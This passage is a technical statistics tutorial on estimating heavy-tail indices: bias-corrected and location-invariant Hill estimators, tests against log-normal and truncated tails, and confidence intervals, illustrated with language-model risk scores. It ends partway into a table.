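The correction works well here even though the formula underestimates the bias at these values of k. The correction subtracts a percentage of H rather than of γ, and because the bias inflates H, this makes the amount subtracted larger. The two errors nearly cancel at k = 30.

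The calculation assumes that we know β and ρ. With β = 1 and ρ = −1, the same H of 0.5 becomes 0.498, and with ρ = −0.5 it becomes 0.467. The largest and smallest of these answers differ by more than the standard error of H.

A weighted version, published in 2008 by Ivette Gomes, Laurens de Haan and Lígia Henriques-Rodrigues, corrects each log-ratio separately. It multiplies log(X(i)/X(k+1)) by exp(−β(n/k)^ρ·ψ_i), with

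ψ_i = [1 − (i/k)^(−ρ)] / [ρ·log(i/k)].

For i = k, ψ_i takes its limiting value of 1. In the Burr example with k = 30, the weighting reduces the largest log-ratio by 19% and those near the threshold by about 27%. The weighted and unweighted versions performed similarly in the 2005 simulations.

Both are called minimum-variance reduced-bias estimators, because for large samples their variance stays at γ²/k if β and ρ are estimated from a much larger number of top values, k₁. Misjudging the bias by a given fraction shifts the corrected estimate by only that fraction of the bias. If the bias is 10% of γ and we misjudge it by a fifth, the corrected estimate is off by 2% of γ, which is small compared with the standard deviation of H at k = 30, about 18% of γ. If we instead estimate the bias from the same 30 values, the random error in that estimate is at least as large as the random error in H.

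### How to estimate ρ and β

The usual estimator of ρ compares three averages: M₁ of the log-ratios, M₂ of their squares and M₃ of their cubes. For exact Pareto data, M₁, (M₂/2)^(1/2) and (M₃/6)^(1/3) all estimate γ. A departure from the power law shifts them by different amounts, and the ratio of the differences depends on ρ but not on γ or β. One version takes logarithms first:

T = [log M₁ − (1/2)·log(M₂/2)] / [(1/2)·log(M₂/2) − (1/3)·log(M₃/6)].

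In large samples T approaches 3(1 − ρ)/(3 − ρ), and solving for ρ gives the estimate −|3(T − 1)/(T − 3)|. This limit is 1.5 when ρ = −1 and 1.15 when ρ = −0.25, so a modest error in T can change the estimate a lot. A second version, for ρ below −1, omits the logarithms. Caeiro and colleagues recommend plotting both estimates against k and choosing the more stable one. They consider the choice of version more important than the choice of k₁.

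Given ρ, the estimate of β comes from the scaled spacings. Let w_j = (j/k₁)^(−ρ), which gives more weight to spacings near the lower threshold, and let avg denote an average over the top k₁ ranks. Then

β = (k₁/n)^ρ · [avg(w)·avg(Z) − avg(wZ)] / [avg(w)·avg(wZ) − avg(w²Z)].

The "larger part of the sample" is almost all of it. The 2005 paper sets k₁ to the smaller of 2n^0.995/log log n and n − 1, which for 3,000 scores is 2,771. The 2008 simulations use n^0.999, or 2,976. The theory requires k₁/n to shrink to zero, and n^0.999/n does, but it falls below one half only when n exceeds 10^301.

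Working so far from the tail makes the bias estimate sensitive to errors in ρ. Henriques-Rodrigues, Caeiro and Gomes (2026) show in *Nonlinear Reduced-Bias Extreme Value Index Estimators* that an error in ρ changes the estimated bias in proportion to log(k₁/k). With k = 30 and k₁ = 2,771, an estimate of ρ that is 0.1 too close to zero makes the estimated bias nearly 60% too large.

Belzile and Davison consider this parameter too noisy for choosing k. Using nearly the whole sample reduces the noise, but the main danger is then that the middle of the distribution will produce a stable but irrelevant estimate.

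### How much the correction helps in simulations

In 2005, Caeiro and colleagues simulated 50,000 samples from each of seven distributions, with ρ between −2 and −0.5. For samples of 1,000, the root mean squared error of the Hill estimator was 1.15 to 2.94 times that of the unweighted corrected estimator when each used its own best k. The ratio was largest for the Burr distribution with ρ = −1. With ρ = −0.5, the ratio was about 1.3.

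Much of this gain depends on knowing the best k for the corrected estimator, and the 2005 paper notes that there was no suitable method for finding it. When both estimators used the k that was best for Hill, the ratio was only 1.04 to 1.22. For samples of 200 from the Cauchy distribution, the corrected estimator was about 10% worse at that k.

In October 2026, Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues compared estimators on simulated samples of 50 to 5,000 values, with 2,500 samples for each size and distribution. The table gives the root mean squared error as a percentage of γ for samples of 2,500 values, the size closest to the risk-score example. The last column is for the best of twelve newer variants, which replace the average of the log-ratios with other kinds of mean.

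| Distribution | ρ | Hill | Corrected Hill | Best newer variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fréchet | −1 | 6.7% | 5.5% | 5.5% |
| Burr | −0.8 | 10.5% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Generalized Pareto | −1 | 8.3% | 3.9% | 3.8% |
| Absolute value of Student's t, 2 degrees of freedom | −1 | 9.6% | 3.5% | 3.0% |

Correcting the bias cut the error by more than half for three of the four distributions. The newer variants brought smaller further improvements, and the best one depended on the distribution. In Fréchet samples of 100, all the nonlinear variants had larger errors than even the plain Hill estimator. The study's Fréchet results contradict the claim in its summary that every new class beats the corrected Hill estimator.

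These numbers are again for the best k. All four distributions have ρ between −1 and −0.8, so the study does not test the case where the Hill estimator most needs correction. They are also textbook distributions, each with a single smooth formula for the whole range of values.

The corrected estimator reduced the error by 12% to 32% even in samples of 50. Those simulated samples were complete, so they included the middle of the distribution, from which the method estimates β and ρ. The result is therefore not evidence of how the method would perform on only the top 50 scores from a sample of 3,000.

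On real data, the main visible effect of the correction is a flatter plot. Caeiro and colleagues estimated ρ as −0.69 for 748 daily rises in the euro against the dollar. The Hill estimate rounded to 0.3 for 126 consecutive values of k, and the corrected estimate did so for 266. A longer stretch makes it easier to choose an estimate, but it is subject to the same doubts as any plateau.

Different corrections can still give estimates that differ by more than their standard errors. Henriques-Rodrigues and colleagues analysed 5,844 daily flows of the Whiteadder, a river in the UK, and chose k from a stretch where the estimates were stable. The Hill estimate was 0.555 with k = 942, and the corrected Hill estimate was 0.545 with k = 3,028. The nonlinear variants gave estimates from 0.475 to 0.565, the highest of which used 5,101 values, or 87% of the sample. Their standard errors were only about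 0.01, but these leave out the remaining bias and the uncertainty in β, ρ and k.

### Corrections for a few dozen top scores

With all 3,000 risk scores, we can compute a corrected estimate at k = 30. Whether it improves on the plain estimate depends on the scores below the top 1%, which almost entirely determine β and ρ. Those scores may come from inputs that have little in common with the most dangerous ones.

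The earlier mixture of two Pareto distributions shows how the correction can fail. Its tail index is 0.5, but H averages only 0.274 from the top 1%. Applied to the whole of a very large sample, the formulas for ρ and β give about −0.48 and −0.03, while the true values are −1 and −9,900. The corrected estimate is 0.275. The correction is based on scores that nearly all come from the lighter component.

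In this example, the intermediate quantity T is 0.62, although any negative ρ should give a value between 1 and 3. The absolute value in the formula for ρ hides this problem by producing an ordinary-looking estimate of −0.48, so it is worth checking T before using the estimate.

When β is positive, correcting the bias lowers the estimate of γ and makes extreme scores look rarer. If the estimated bias is too large, the corrected estimate may be less safe than the uncorrected one. Gösgens and colleagues analyse how often a corrected Hill estimator makes a large error, but they subtract the true bias and give no method for estimating it from data.

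Someone who kept only the top 50 scores can't use the minimum-variance estimators, because they have no larger part of the sample from which to estimate β and ρ. Caeiro and colleagues recommend replacing Hill's estimator with theirs even for people who have only a few top values, but those people would need to get β and ρ from somewhere else.

The regression can still be run with ρ fixed at −1. If the true γ is 0.5, the estimate from the 49 spacings would have a standard deviation of about 0.14, no better than a plain Hill estimate from 12 values. If the true ρ is −0.25, this regression would remove only about a third of the leading bias.

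A more modest use of the correction formula is to test how much the estimate depends on the assumed β and ρ. If we know that the 50 scores came from 3,000, we can calculate the corrected estimate for several pairs of values. At k = 30, the uncorrected estimate is 0.5. As ρ goes from −0.25 to −1, the corrected estimate rises from 0.37 to 0.50 if β = 1, and falls from 0.63 to 0.50 if β = −1.

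## What happens if every score is shifted by a constant?

A Hill estimate can also be biased because of where zero lies on the scale. Multiplying every score by a constant leaves H unchanged, but adding a constant changes H because it changes the ratios between scores. For example, the ratio of 20 to 10 is 2, but it falls to 1.5 if we add 10 to both scores and rises to 3 if we subtract 5 from both. The shift doesn't change the true tail index, because any fixed constant is negligible next to a large enough value, but the top 30 scores in a sample may not be large enough for the constant to be negligible.

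Suppose that the risk scores follow a Pareto distribution with γ = 0.5 above a threshold u. After we add a constant c to every score, the average of H is

u/c − (u/c)²·log(1 + c/u).

With u = 10 and c = 10 this is 1 − log 2, or 0.31. The table also shows forecasts for rarer scores. We extend the fitted power law using the average H, then undo the shift so that the forecasts are comparable.

| Constant added | New threshold | Average H | Forecast 1-in-10,000 score | Forecast 1-in-a-million score |
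|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5 | 0.77 | 180 | 6,200 |
| 0 | 10 | 0.50 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.31 | 72 | 330 |
| 100 | 110 | 0.08 | 56 | 120 |

The second row is correct. The other rows describe the same scores with a different zero, and their forecasts for the 1-in-a-million score differ by a factor of about 50. We can make the average H any positive number by choosing c. Subtracting 7 from every score gives an average H of 1.03, which would suggest a distribution with no finite mean.

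The Hill plot may not reveal the problem. If the scores are Pareto down to 1 and we add 10, H averages 0.36 at k = 10 and 0.31 at k = 30, a fall that random error easily hides. *Peaks Over Random Threshold Methodology for Tail Index and High Quantile Estimation*, by Araújo Santos, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2006), describes a simulation of 500 values from a Pareto distribution with γ = 1, to which they then added 100. The shift moves the level exceeded with probability 1 in 500 from 500 to 600, but at k = 50 the average H drops to 0.24, and extending that tail puts the level at only about 280. They warn that forecasts from shifted data can be stable over a range of k and still be far from the target.

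### Why the effect fades slowly

After adding c, the log-ratio of a score X to the threshold is

log((X + c)/(u + c)) = log(X/u) + log(1 + c/X) − log(1 + c/u).

If c is small compared with u, this is approximately log(X/u) − (c/u)·(1 − u/X). For a Pareto tail, u/X has mean 1/(1 + γ), so the shift changes the average of H by about

−[γ/(1 + γ)]·c/u.

The threshold u is near U(n/k), which grows like (n/k)^γ. The bias from the shift therefore shrinks like (n/k)^(−γ), the same rate as for a tail with second-order parameter −γ.

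Araújo Santos and colleagues prove the general version. The shift adds a term to the usual bias, A(n/k)/(1 − ρ), and whichever term shrinks more slowly dominates in large samples. Shifted data therefore have a second-order parameter of ρ or −γ, whichever is closer to zero, unless the two are equal and the terms cancel. A Fréchet distribution with γ = 0.5 has ρ = −1, and adding any nonzero constant changes ρ to −0.5. In the earlier Burr example, with γ = 0.37 and ρ = −0.25, a shift changes H but not ρ.

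When γ is small, even a huge sample doesn't remove the effect. In the next table, the added constant equals the threshold of a sample of 3,000 Pareto values with k = 30. The last column uses the same constant and k, but with 3 million values.

| γ | Average H, n = 3,000 | Average H, n = 3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.07 |

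To make the shift bias ten times smaller, n/k has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/γ). That is 100 when γ = 0.5 and 10 billion when γ = 0.1.

A shift can also remove bias. For example, adding 2 to every value from the generalized Pareto distribution with γ = 0.5 and scale 1 gives an exact Pareto distribution. In 2003, Ivette Gomes and Orlando Oliveira proposed tuning the shift until the Hill plot is stable. But the right constant depends on the unknown distribution, and the plot can be stable around a wrong estimate.

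### Measuring from a value in the upper tail

An estimator is location invariant if adding a constant to all the data leaves it unchanged. The simplest way to achieve this is to measure every value from another value in the sample, since the constant then cancels. Fraga Alves (2001), in *A Location Invariant Hill-Type Estimator*, did this with two thresholds. The estimator averages over the top k₀ values and measures them from the lower threshold X(k+1), with k₀ much smaller than k:

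F = (1/k₀) × the sum over i = 1, …, k₀ of log[(X(i) − X(k+1))/(X(k₀+1) − X(k+1))].

For the six invented values used earlier (50, 20, 18, 12, 11 and 10), k = 5 and k₀ = 2 give the ratios 40/8 and 10/8. The average of their logarithms is 0.92, and adding a constant to all six values does not change it. The ordinary Hill estimate at k = 2 is 0.56, but it falls to 0.42 if we add 10 to each value.

Subtracting X(k+1) is itself a shift, so it introduces a bias. Putting c = −U(n/k) into the formula for the shift bias, with the threshold at U(n/k₀), gives

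bias of F ≈ [γ/(1 + γ)]·(k₀/k)^γ

for a Pareto tail. The variance is about γ²/k₀. A small k₀ makes the estimate noisy, and a k₀ close to k makes it biased, even for exact Pareto data at the correct zero, where the Hill estimator has no bias at all. With γ = 0.5 and k₀ = 30, F averages 0.64 if k = 300 and 0.57 if k = 1,000.

Minimising the mean squared error for a Pareto tail gives k₀ = 1.5·√k when γ = 0.5, but for other values the formula requires knowing γ. *A Location-Invariant Estimator of Extremal Quantile Treatment Effects for Heavy-Tailed Distributions* instead makes the bias negligible by letting k₀ grow more slowly than k^(2γ/(2γ+1)). This bound is √k when γ = 0.5 but only the sixth root of k when γ = 0.1. Rácz, Kertész and Eisler (2009), in *A shift-optimized Hill-type estimator*, accordingly describe slow convergence as the drawback of the method.

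The bias also makes confidence intervals contain γ less often than they should. Li, Peng and Nadarajah (2008), in *A class of unbiased location invariant Hill-type estimators for heavy tailed distributions*, simulated nominal 95% intervals for a Burr distribution with γ = 0.5. Intervals based on Fraga Alves' estimator contained γ in about 70% of samples of 200 and 73% of samples of 2,000. Their own version adds a tuning exponent that cancels the leading bias, and its intervals contained γ in 96% to 99% of samples. But for samples of 2,000, its intervals had an average length of 0.82, compared with 0.24 for those based on Fraga Alves' estimator. The required exponent also depends on γ, and Li and colleagues set it using the true value.

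### Subtracting a sample quantile

Araújo Santos and colleagues measure the data from a value in the main part of the sample, such as the median. They call the approach PORT, for peaks over random threshold. If Q is the chosen sample quantile, the PORT-Hill estimator is

P = (1/k) × the sum over i = 1, …, k of log[(X(i) − Q)/(X(k+1) − Q)].

Q converges to a fixed number as the sample grows, while the threshold X(k+1) keeps rising, so the effect of subtracting Q eventually vanishes. The large-sample variance remains γ²/k, as for Hill. However, PORT requires choosing a quantile, and its bias depends on where that quantile lies. If the risk scores are Pareto from 1 upwards, their median is 1.41, and P averages 0.55 at k = 30 whatever constant we add. That is slightly worse than the Hill estimate of 0.50 at the correct zero, but much better than the 0.31 we get after adding 10.

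Subtracting the minimum gives an average of 0.54 here, but it is risky when the distribution has no lower limit. The minimum then keeps falling as the sample grows, and the estimator is not consistent. In a sample of 3,000 from Student's t with 2 degrees of freedom, the minimum is typically about −39 and X(31) is about 7. Subtracting the minimum raises the threshold from about 7 to about 46, and the estimate drops to about 0.12, although γ is 0.5. Araújo Santos and colleagues warn that the plot may then be flat at a value far from the true one. They consider it safe for consistency to subtract any quantile strictly above the minimum, but don't claim that this always beats the ordinary estimator.

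A forecast of an extreme score needs a similar adjustment. Multiplying the threshold by a power of the extrapolation factor gives a forecast that depends on the zero point, even if the estimate of γ does not. The PORT forecast instead multiplies X(k+1) − Q by that power and then adds Q back, so adding a constant to every score moves the forecast by exactly that constant. For the 1-in-10,000 risk score, the PORT forecast is about 111 in the original units, compared with a true value of 100.

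The bias-corrected Hill estimators from the previous section also depend on location. *The PORTSEA (Portuguese School of Extremes and Applications) and a few personal scientific achievements* (2024) describes PORT versions of these estimators and of the estimators of the second-order parameters.

### Fitting the shift

We can also treat the zero point as unknown and estimate it together with γ. Aban and Meerschaert (2001), in *Shifted Hill's Estimator for Heavy Tails*, assume that the exceedance probability is C·(x − s)^(−1/γ) above the threshold, and they fit the shift s by maximum likelihood. For a given s, the estimate of γ is the Hill estimate of the values X(i) − s. The fitted s is the one for which

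the average of (X(k+1) − s)/(X(i) − s) over the top k values = 1/(1 + γ).

This is the same mean, 1/(1 + γ), as in the derivation of the shift bias, so solving the equation gives the s that makes the average ratio match that of a Pareto tail. A solution always exists if the standard deviation of the excesses X(i) − X(k+1) is larger than their mean. With very few values, there may be no solution.

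For the six invented values, the fitted shift is about −12 and the estimate of γ falls from 0.63 to 0.37. But the data are only about 5% more likely under this fit than under the ordinary Hill fit with s = 0, so they are little evidence for choosing one over the other.

The model is the same as a generalized Pareto distribution for the excesses over the threshold, and the variance for that fit is (1 + γ)²/k in large samples. When γ = 0.5, this is nine times the variance of the Hill estimator. The next table compares the methods on the risk scores, assuming they are Pareto from 1 upwards. Each estimate averages 30 log-ratios.

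| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Hill, correct zero | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| Hill, 10 added to every score | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Fraga Alves, k₀ = 30 and k = 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| PORT-Hill, median subtracted | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Shifted Hill | 0.50 in large samples | 0.27 |

With only 30 values, fitting the shift can be worse than ignoring it. When 10 is added to every score, the plain Hill estimate has a root mean squared error of about 0.20, which is less than the standard deviation of the estimate that fits the shift. When 100 is added, the plain estimate is 0.42 too low, and fitting the shift is worthwhile.

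Aban and Meerschaert tested their method on 1,000 samples of 20,000 values from the stable law with tail exponent 1.8 (γ = 0.56), the distribution that produced the false plateau earlier. With the top 500 values, the Hill estimate averaged 0.375 and the shifted version averaged 0.592. Shifting raised the standard deviation from 0.019 to 0.068 but reduced the root mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.08. They conclude that the Hill estimator's problem with these data is "nothing more than a failure to account for a shift".

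The fitted shift does not identify a true zero. The simulated law was already symmetric around zero, so there was no shift to recover, and the median fitted shift fell from 1.7 with the top 250 values to 1.2 with the top 750. The extra parameter was approximating the curvature of the tail, which is useful, but the ordinary Hill estimator performed better for stable laws with heavier tails.

Rácz and colleagues choose the shift and k together. For each k, they find the shift that makes the tail straightest on a log-log plot and compute the Hill estimate. They then choose k by the distance rule of Clauset, Shalizi and Newman. On simulated shifted Pareto samples of 10,000 values, the average estimates were within 2% of the true tail exponents, with standard deviations of 5% to 6%. With the correct shift known in advance, the Hill estimator could have used all 10,000 values, and its standard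 deviation would have been 1%.

They also propose checking that the tail exponent times the fitted shift, divided by the largest value, is small. If it isn't, the shift still matters for the largest values in the sample, and the power law would appear only at values beyond them. For trade sizes, about 10% of 1,000 large US stocks had a ratio of 0.1 or more. For the risk scores with 10 added, the largest would typically be about 76, which gives a ratio of 2 × 10/76, or about 0.26.

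### Does the score have a natural zero?

Dollar losses, waiting times and river flows have a natural zero, meaning none of the quantity, so it makes sense to call one value twice another. A river's level has no natural zero if the gauge measures it from a chosen mark, so two gauges at the same place with different marks would give different Hill estimates for the same floods.

Many scores from language models have an arbitrary zero, like the river level. A reward model, for example, is trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and its predictions usually depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to all its scores would change none of these predictions, but it could change H from 0.5 to 0.31. A Hill estimate for such scores depends on both the tail and the choice of zero, and we can't separate their effects without further information. Comparing the estimates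 for two models is just as difficult if their scores have different zeros.

A natural zero makes the estimate reproducible, but the tail may still be closer to a power law when the scores are measured from another value, as with the generalized Pareto distribution.

If the zero is arbitrary and we have only the top 50 scores, the location-invariant methods have little data to use. Fraga Alves' estimator with k₀ = 10 and k = 49 would average 0.73 for a Pareto tail with γ = 0.5. The shifted Hill estimator from 49 values would have a standard deviation of about 0.21. PORT is more practical because it needs only one number from the rest of the sample, so it is worth recording the median of all 3,000 scores before discarding the other 2,950.

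## What does the estimator report when the tail is not a power law?

Since H is always positive, 1/H looks like a tail exponent even when the tail is not a power law. The table gives the large-sample average of H for four distributions without a power-law tail. In the table, σ is the standard deviation of log X.

| Distribution | ξ | H, top 10% | H, top 1% | H, top 1 in 10,000 | H, top 1 in a million | 1/H, top 1% |
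|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 5.5 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 3.0 |
| Log-normal, σ = 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| Uniform between 0 and 1 | −1 | 0.054 | 0.005 | 0.00005 | 0.0000005 | 199 |

In every row, H goes to zero as the threshold rises, so with an unlimited sample we could tell that the tail is not a power law. For the uniform distribution, the top 1% is enough to tell. The log-normal distribution is much harder to distinguish from a power law. With σ = 2, its top 1% gives an estimated tail exponent of 1.5, which would imply an infinite variance, although all its moments are finite.

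A small H is a warning that the tail may not be a power law. Rácz, Ruppert and Filip (2020), in *Estimation of heavy tails in optical non-linear processes*, suggest considering other models when the estimate is below 0.3, unless there is a good theoretical reason to expect a power law. That rule would flag the exponential distribution at the top 1%, but neither of the log-normal distributions. It would also usually miss one of the paper's examples, a log-normal distribution with σ = 2.8, for which H averages 0.95 at the top 1%.

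### Why the log-normal distribution is so convincing

If X is log-normal, then log X = μ + σZ, where Z is a standard normal variable. Let z be the level that Z exceeds with probability k/n. The log-ratio of X to the threshold is σ(Z − z), and the mean of Z above z is φ(z)/(k/n), where φ is the normal density. The average of H is therefore

σ·[φ(z)·n/k − z].

At the top 1%, z is 2.326 and φ(z) is 0.02665, so the average is σ·(2.665 − 2.326) = 0.339σ.

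For large z, the bracket is close to 1/z, and z grows only like √(2·log(n/k)). To halve H, we have to roughly double z, which means multiplying log(n/k) by about four. Starting from the 1-in-100 level, the threshold would have to move to about the 1-in-100-million level. For the exponential distribution, H is close to 1/log(n/k), so doubling log(n/k) roughly halves H.

The individual log-ratios also look right. Above the threshold, the density of a log-ratio y is proportional to

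e^(−zy/σ) · e^(−y²/(2σ²)).

The first factor is the density for a Pareto tail with exponent z/σ. The second factor makes the tail fall faster than a Pareto tail, but this factor stays above one half until y reaches 1.18σ. Among the top 30 of 3,000 log-normal values, on average only 0.7 have y above 1.18σ.

A log-normal distribution with σ = 1.48 gives an average H of 0.50 at the top 1%, so it could easily have produced the estimate for the 3,000 risk scores.

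### Tails with an upper limit

Some quantities have a fixed upper limit. A probability cannot exceed 1, which matters for forecasts based on the probability that a query elicits some behaviour. Data collection can also impose a limit. *Fitting tails affected by truncation* (Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Reynkens, 2016) describes diamond mines whose recovery process can discard large stones with the waste, so the sample may lack the largest stones that were in the ground.

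Suppose the tail is Pareto above a threshold u, but values above a limit T are missing. Beirlant, Fraga Alves and Gomes (2015), in *Tail fitting for truncated and non-truncated Pareto-type distributions*, give the mean log-ratio, which in terms of γ is

γ − log(T/u)/[(T/u)^(1/γ) − 1].

A saturated light detector instead records every value above its limit T as T, so the mean log-ratio is γ·[1 − (T/u)^(−1/γ)]. The table compares the two cases for γ = 0.5.

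| Limit, as a multiple of the threshold | H, larger values missing | H, larger values recorded at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.38 |

If scores cannot exceed ten times the threshold, H barely changes, but extending the fitted tail puts the 1-in-a-million score at about 100 times the threshold, far above the limit. The limit is hard to detect from the sample because, even without one, about three-quarters of samples of 3,000 would contain no score above ten times the threshold.

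In theory, any fixed limit of the first kind, however high, makes the extreme value index −1. In practice, the limit matters only if it affects the observed values. *Understanding heavy tails in a bounded world* (2010) makes a similar distinction for sums. They behave as if the tail were heavy when the limit is so high that hardly any observation would have reached it, and as if the tail were light when the limit removes many observations.

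A simple test for a limit, which Inmaculada Aban, Mark Meerschaert and Anna Panorska proposed in 2006, uses

k·(X(k+1)/X(1))^(1/H).

This is the number of values, out of k, that we would expect above the observed maximum if the fitted Pareto tail had no upper limit. A large number suggests that a limit has cut the tail short. Without a limit, the number roughly follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so the p-value is e to the power of minus that number. For the six invented values used earlier, with 10 as the threshold and 50 as the maximum, the number is 0.39 and the p-value is 0.67.

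With 30 values, the test is weak. If γ = 0.5 and scores above three times the threshold are missing, the limit lowers H from 0.50 to 0.36. Typical values of H and the maximum then give a p-value of about 0.16, so the test does not reject an unlimited power law at the usual 5% level.

When a limit is visible, we can solve the formula above for γ, using the sample maximum as T. Beirlant and colleagues report this fit for the 21 deadliest of 124 earthquakes with at least 1,000 deaths. The Hill estimate of the tail exponent was 0.90, while the fit with a limit gave 0.43, which implies a heavier power-law tail. The Hill estimate was higher because it does not account for the large values that the limit removes.

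### Estimators that can return zero or a negative number

In 1989, Arnold Dekkers, John Einmahl and Laurens de Haan published the moment estimator, which works for all three kinds of tail. It adds a correction to H:

moment estimate = H + 1 − ½/(1 − H²/M₂),

where M₂ is the average of the squared log-ratios. The correction is easier to understand in terms of their coefficient of variation, or CV, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean. The formula then becomes

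moment estimate = H + ½·(1 − 1/CV²).

For a Pareto tail, the log-ratios are exponential and have a CV of 1, so the correction is zero on average in large samples. Uniform data just below their upper limit give nearly evenly distributed log-ratios with CV² = 1/3, so the correction is −1. For the six invented values, the moment estimate is 0.44 and H is 0.63.

Another option is to fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the excesses over the threshold, since its shape parameter can have either sign. At a finite threshold, the best shape differs from the limiting one. Belzile and Davison calculate this intermediate shape as the rate at which the reciprocal of the hazard changes at the threshold, where the hazard is the density divided by the exceedance probability. The last column below is calculated with this formula, and the other columns are large-sample averages.

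| Distribution, top 1% | Hill | Moment | Generalized Pareto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto, γ = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1.48 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| Log-normal, σ = 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Exponential | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Uniform | 0.005 | −1.00 | −1 |

The moment estimator and the generalized Pareto fit both correctly identify the exponential and uniform distributions, but neither identifies the log-normal ones. They are also much less precise than the Hill estimator. For a Pareto tail with γ = 0.5 and k = 30, the large-sample standard deviation is 0.09 for Hill, 0.20 for the moment estimator and 0.27 for the generalized Pareto fit. With standard deviations as large as the last two, the difference between the first two rows would be undetectable.

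The agreement check that Voitalov and colleagues recommend may not help here either. They call network data a power law if the Hill, moment and kernel-based estimates all exceed 1/4, a cutoff they describe as arbitrary. For the log-normal distribution with σ = 1.48, the Hill and moment estimates would on average be well above 1/4.

One of their own examples is a Pareto density with index 1 multiplied by e^(−x/500). Its true extreme value index is 0, but the moment estimator gives values near 1 until the sample is much larger than 500. They also cite a model of growing networks whose limiting distribution has no power-law tail, although the departure from a power law is not noticeable until the network has about 10^17 nodes.

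### Quantile plots and likelihood ratios

A Pareto quantile plot graphs log X(i) against −log(i/n). For a Pareto tail, the points lie near a straight line with slope γ. A log-normal tail or an upper limit makes the plot flatten towards the right, where the largest values are.

With few values, the flattening is hard to see. For the log-normal distribution with σ = 1.48, the slope is 0.49 between the 1-in-100 and 1-in-1,000 levels and 0.40 between the 1-in-1,000 and 1-in-10,000 levels. At the 1-in-3,000 level, where the largest of the 3,000 scores might fall, the log-normal curve is only 0.11 below the Pareto line. This gap is much smaller than the standard deviation of the logarithm of the largest Pareto score, which is 0.64.

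A likelihood ratio compares how probable the data are under the Pareto and log-normal models. If y is the log of the ratio of a value to the threshold, the log-normal density of y above the threshold is proportional to e^(−ay − by²), and setting b = 0 gives the Pareto model. Because the Pareto is a limiting case of the log-normal, the best log-normal fit to the values above the threshold is always at least as good as the best Pareto fit. A likelihood comparison can therefore reject the power law in favour of the log-normal, but not the reverse.

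This density depends on the data only through y and y², so the likelihoods depend only on the average log-ratio and the average squared log-ratio. Rescaling the log-ratios does not affect the comparison, so the result depends only on their CV. If the CV is 1 or more, the Pareto model fits as well as any log-normal. If it is below 1, some log-normal fits better, but only a low enough CV rules out chance.

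*Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails* by del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart (2011) gives simulated critical values for the CV. In samples of 50 exponential values, the median CV is 0.96 and 5% of CVs are below 0.79. A log-normal distribution will therefore fit better than a power law in more than half of samples of 50 from an exact power law. In the top 1% of a log-normal distribution, the log-ratios have a CV of 0.92 for any σ, which is well within the range that chance can produce in samples of 50 from a power law.

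### How much data it takes

We estimate from these figures that, when the data are log-normal, a test at the 5% level needs about 800 values above the 1-in-100 threshold, or 80,000 values in total, to reject a power law in 80% of samples. With 50 values above that threshold, it would reject a power law in only about 12% of samples.

Lowering the threshold makes the test more powerful because the log-normal tail bends more there. At the top 10%, the CV is 0.87 and the test needs about 290 values, which a sample of 3,000 would provide. But rejecting a power law for the top 10% does not rule one out further up. For example, the earlier distribution with exceedance probability 1/(1 + x²) has a true power-law tail, yet its log-ratios also have a CV below 1 at that threshold.

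Telling a power law from an exponential tail can also be "surprisingly difficult" for popular methods, according to Heyde and Kou (2004) in *On the Controversy over Tailweight of Distributions*, who conclude that clear discrimination needs particularly large samples. One reason is that an exponential tail can lie further out than a power law over the range we observe. For example, when a double exponential distribution and Student's t with 6 degrees of freedom are both scaled to have variance 1, the value exceeded with probability 1 in 1,000 is 4.39 for the double exponential and 4.25 for Student's t. The power law is further out only at rarer levels, such as 1 in 10,000, where the values are 6.02 for the double exponential and 6.55 for Student's t.

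Del Castillo and colleagues measured how often several tests reject an exponential tail when the excesses over the threshold follow a generalized Pareto distribution. Here they calculated the CV from the excesses rather than their logarithms. With 50 excesses and a 5% significance level, the CV test rejected the exponential in 78% of samples when γ was 0.5, 40% when it was 0.25 and 14% when it was 0.1.

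The CV test can miss a distribution that isn't exponential but has the same CV, such as the absolute value of Student's t with 4 degrees of freedom. Even with 2,000 values, the test rejected the exponential in only 38% of samples from this distribution. Del Castillo and colleagues therefore combine the CVs above several thresholds, which raised the rejection rate to between 95% and 98%. With 50 values, however, the combined tests rejected the exponential in only about 15% of samples.

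They also applied a combined test to daily changes in the dollar–yen exchange rate, using the 2,000 largest rises and the 2,000 largest falls. The rises were consistent with an exponential tail (p = 0.78), but the falls were not (p = 0.002). When they looked only at the largest few values, they could not reject the exponential for either.

A few dozen values can therefore settle only the clearest cases. With k = 30, the moment estimate for uniform data would be about −1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so uniform data are easy to distinguish from a Pareto tail with γ = 0.5. An exponential tail is harder to rule out, and 30 values are almost no help in choosing between a power law and a log-normal. For the risk scores, this choice has little effect at the 1-in-10,000 level, where the score is 10 times the threshold under the Pareto tail and 7.8 times under the log-normal with σ = 1.48. It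 matters more at the 1-in-a-million level, where the multiples are 100 and 36.

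## How uncertain is an estimate from a few dozen values?

With H = 0.5 from the 30 largest risk scores, a 95% confidence interval for γ runs from about 0.36 to 0.74. The interval assumes that the scores are independent and the tail is exactly Pareto above the threshold, so it accounts only for random error.

For exact Pareto data, kH/γ follows the gamma distribution with shape k, as we saw when deriving the estimator. With k = 30, 95% of draws lie between 20.24 and 41.65. If 30H/γ is in that range, then γ lies between 30H/41.65 = 0.72H and 30H/20.24 = 1.48H. The table compares this gamma interval with the usual normal interval, H ± 1.96·H/√k.

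| k | Gamma interval | Normal interval | Gamma interval if H = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
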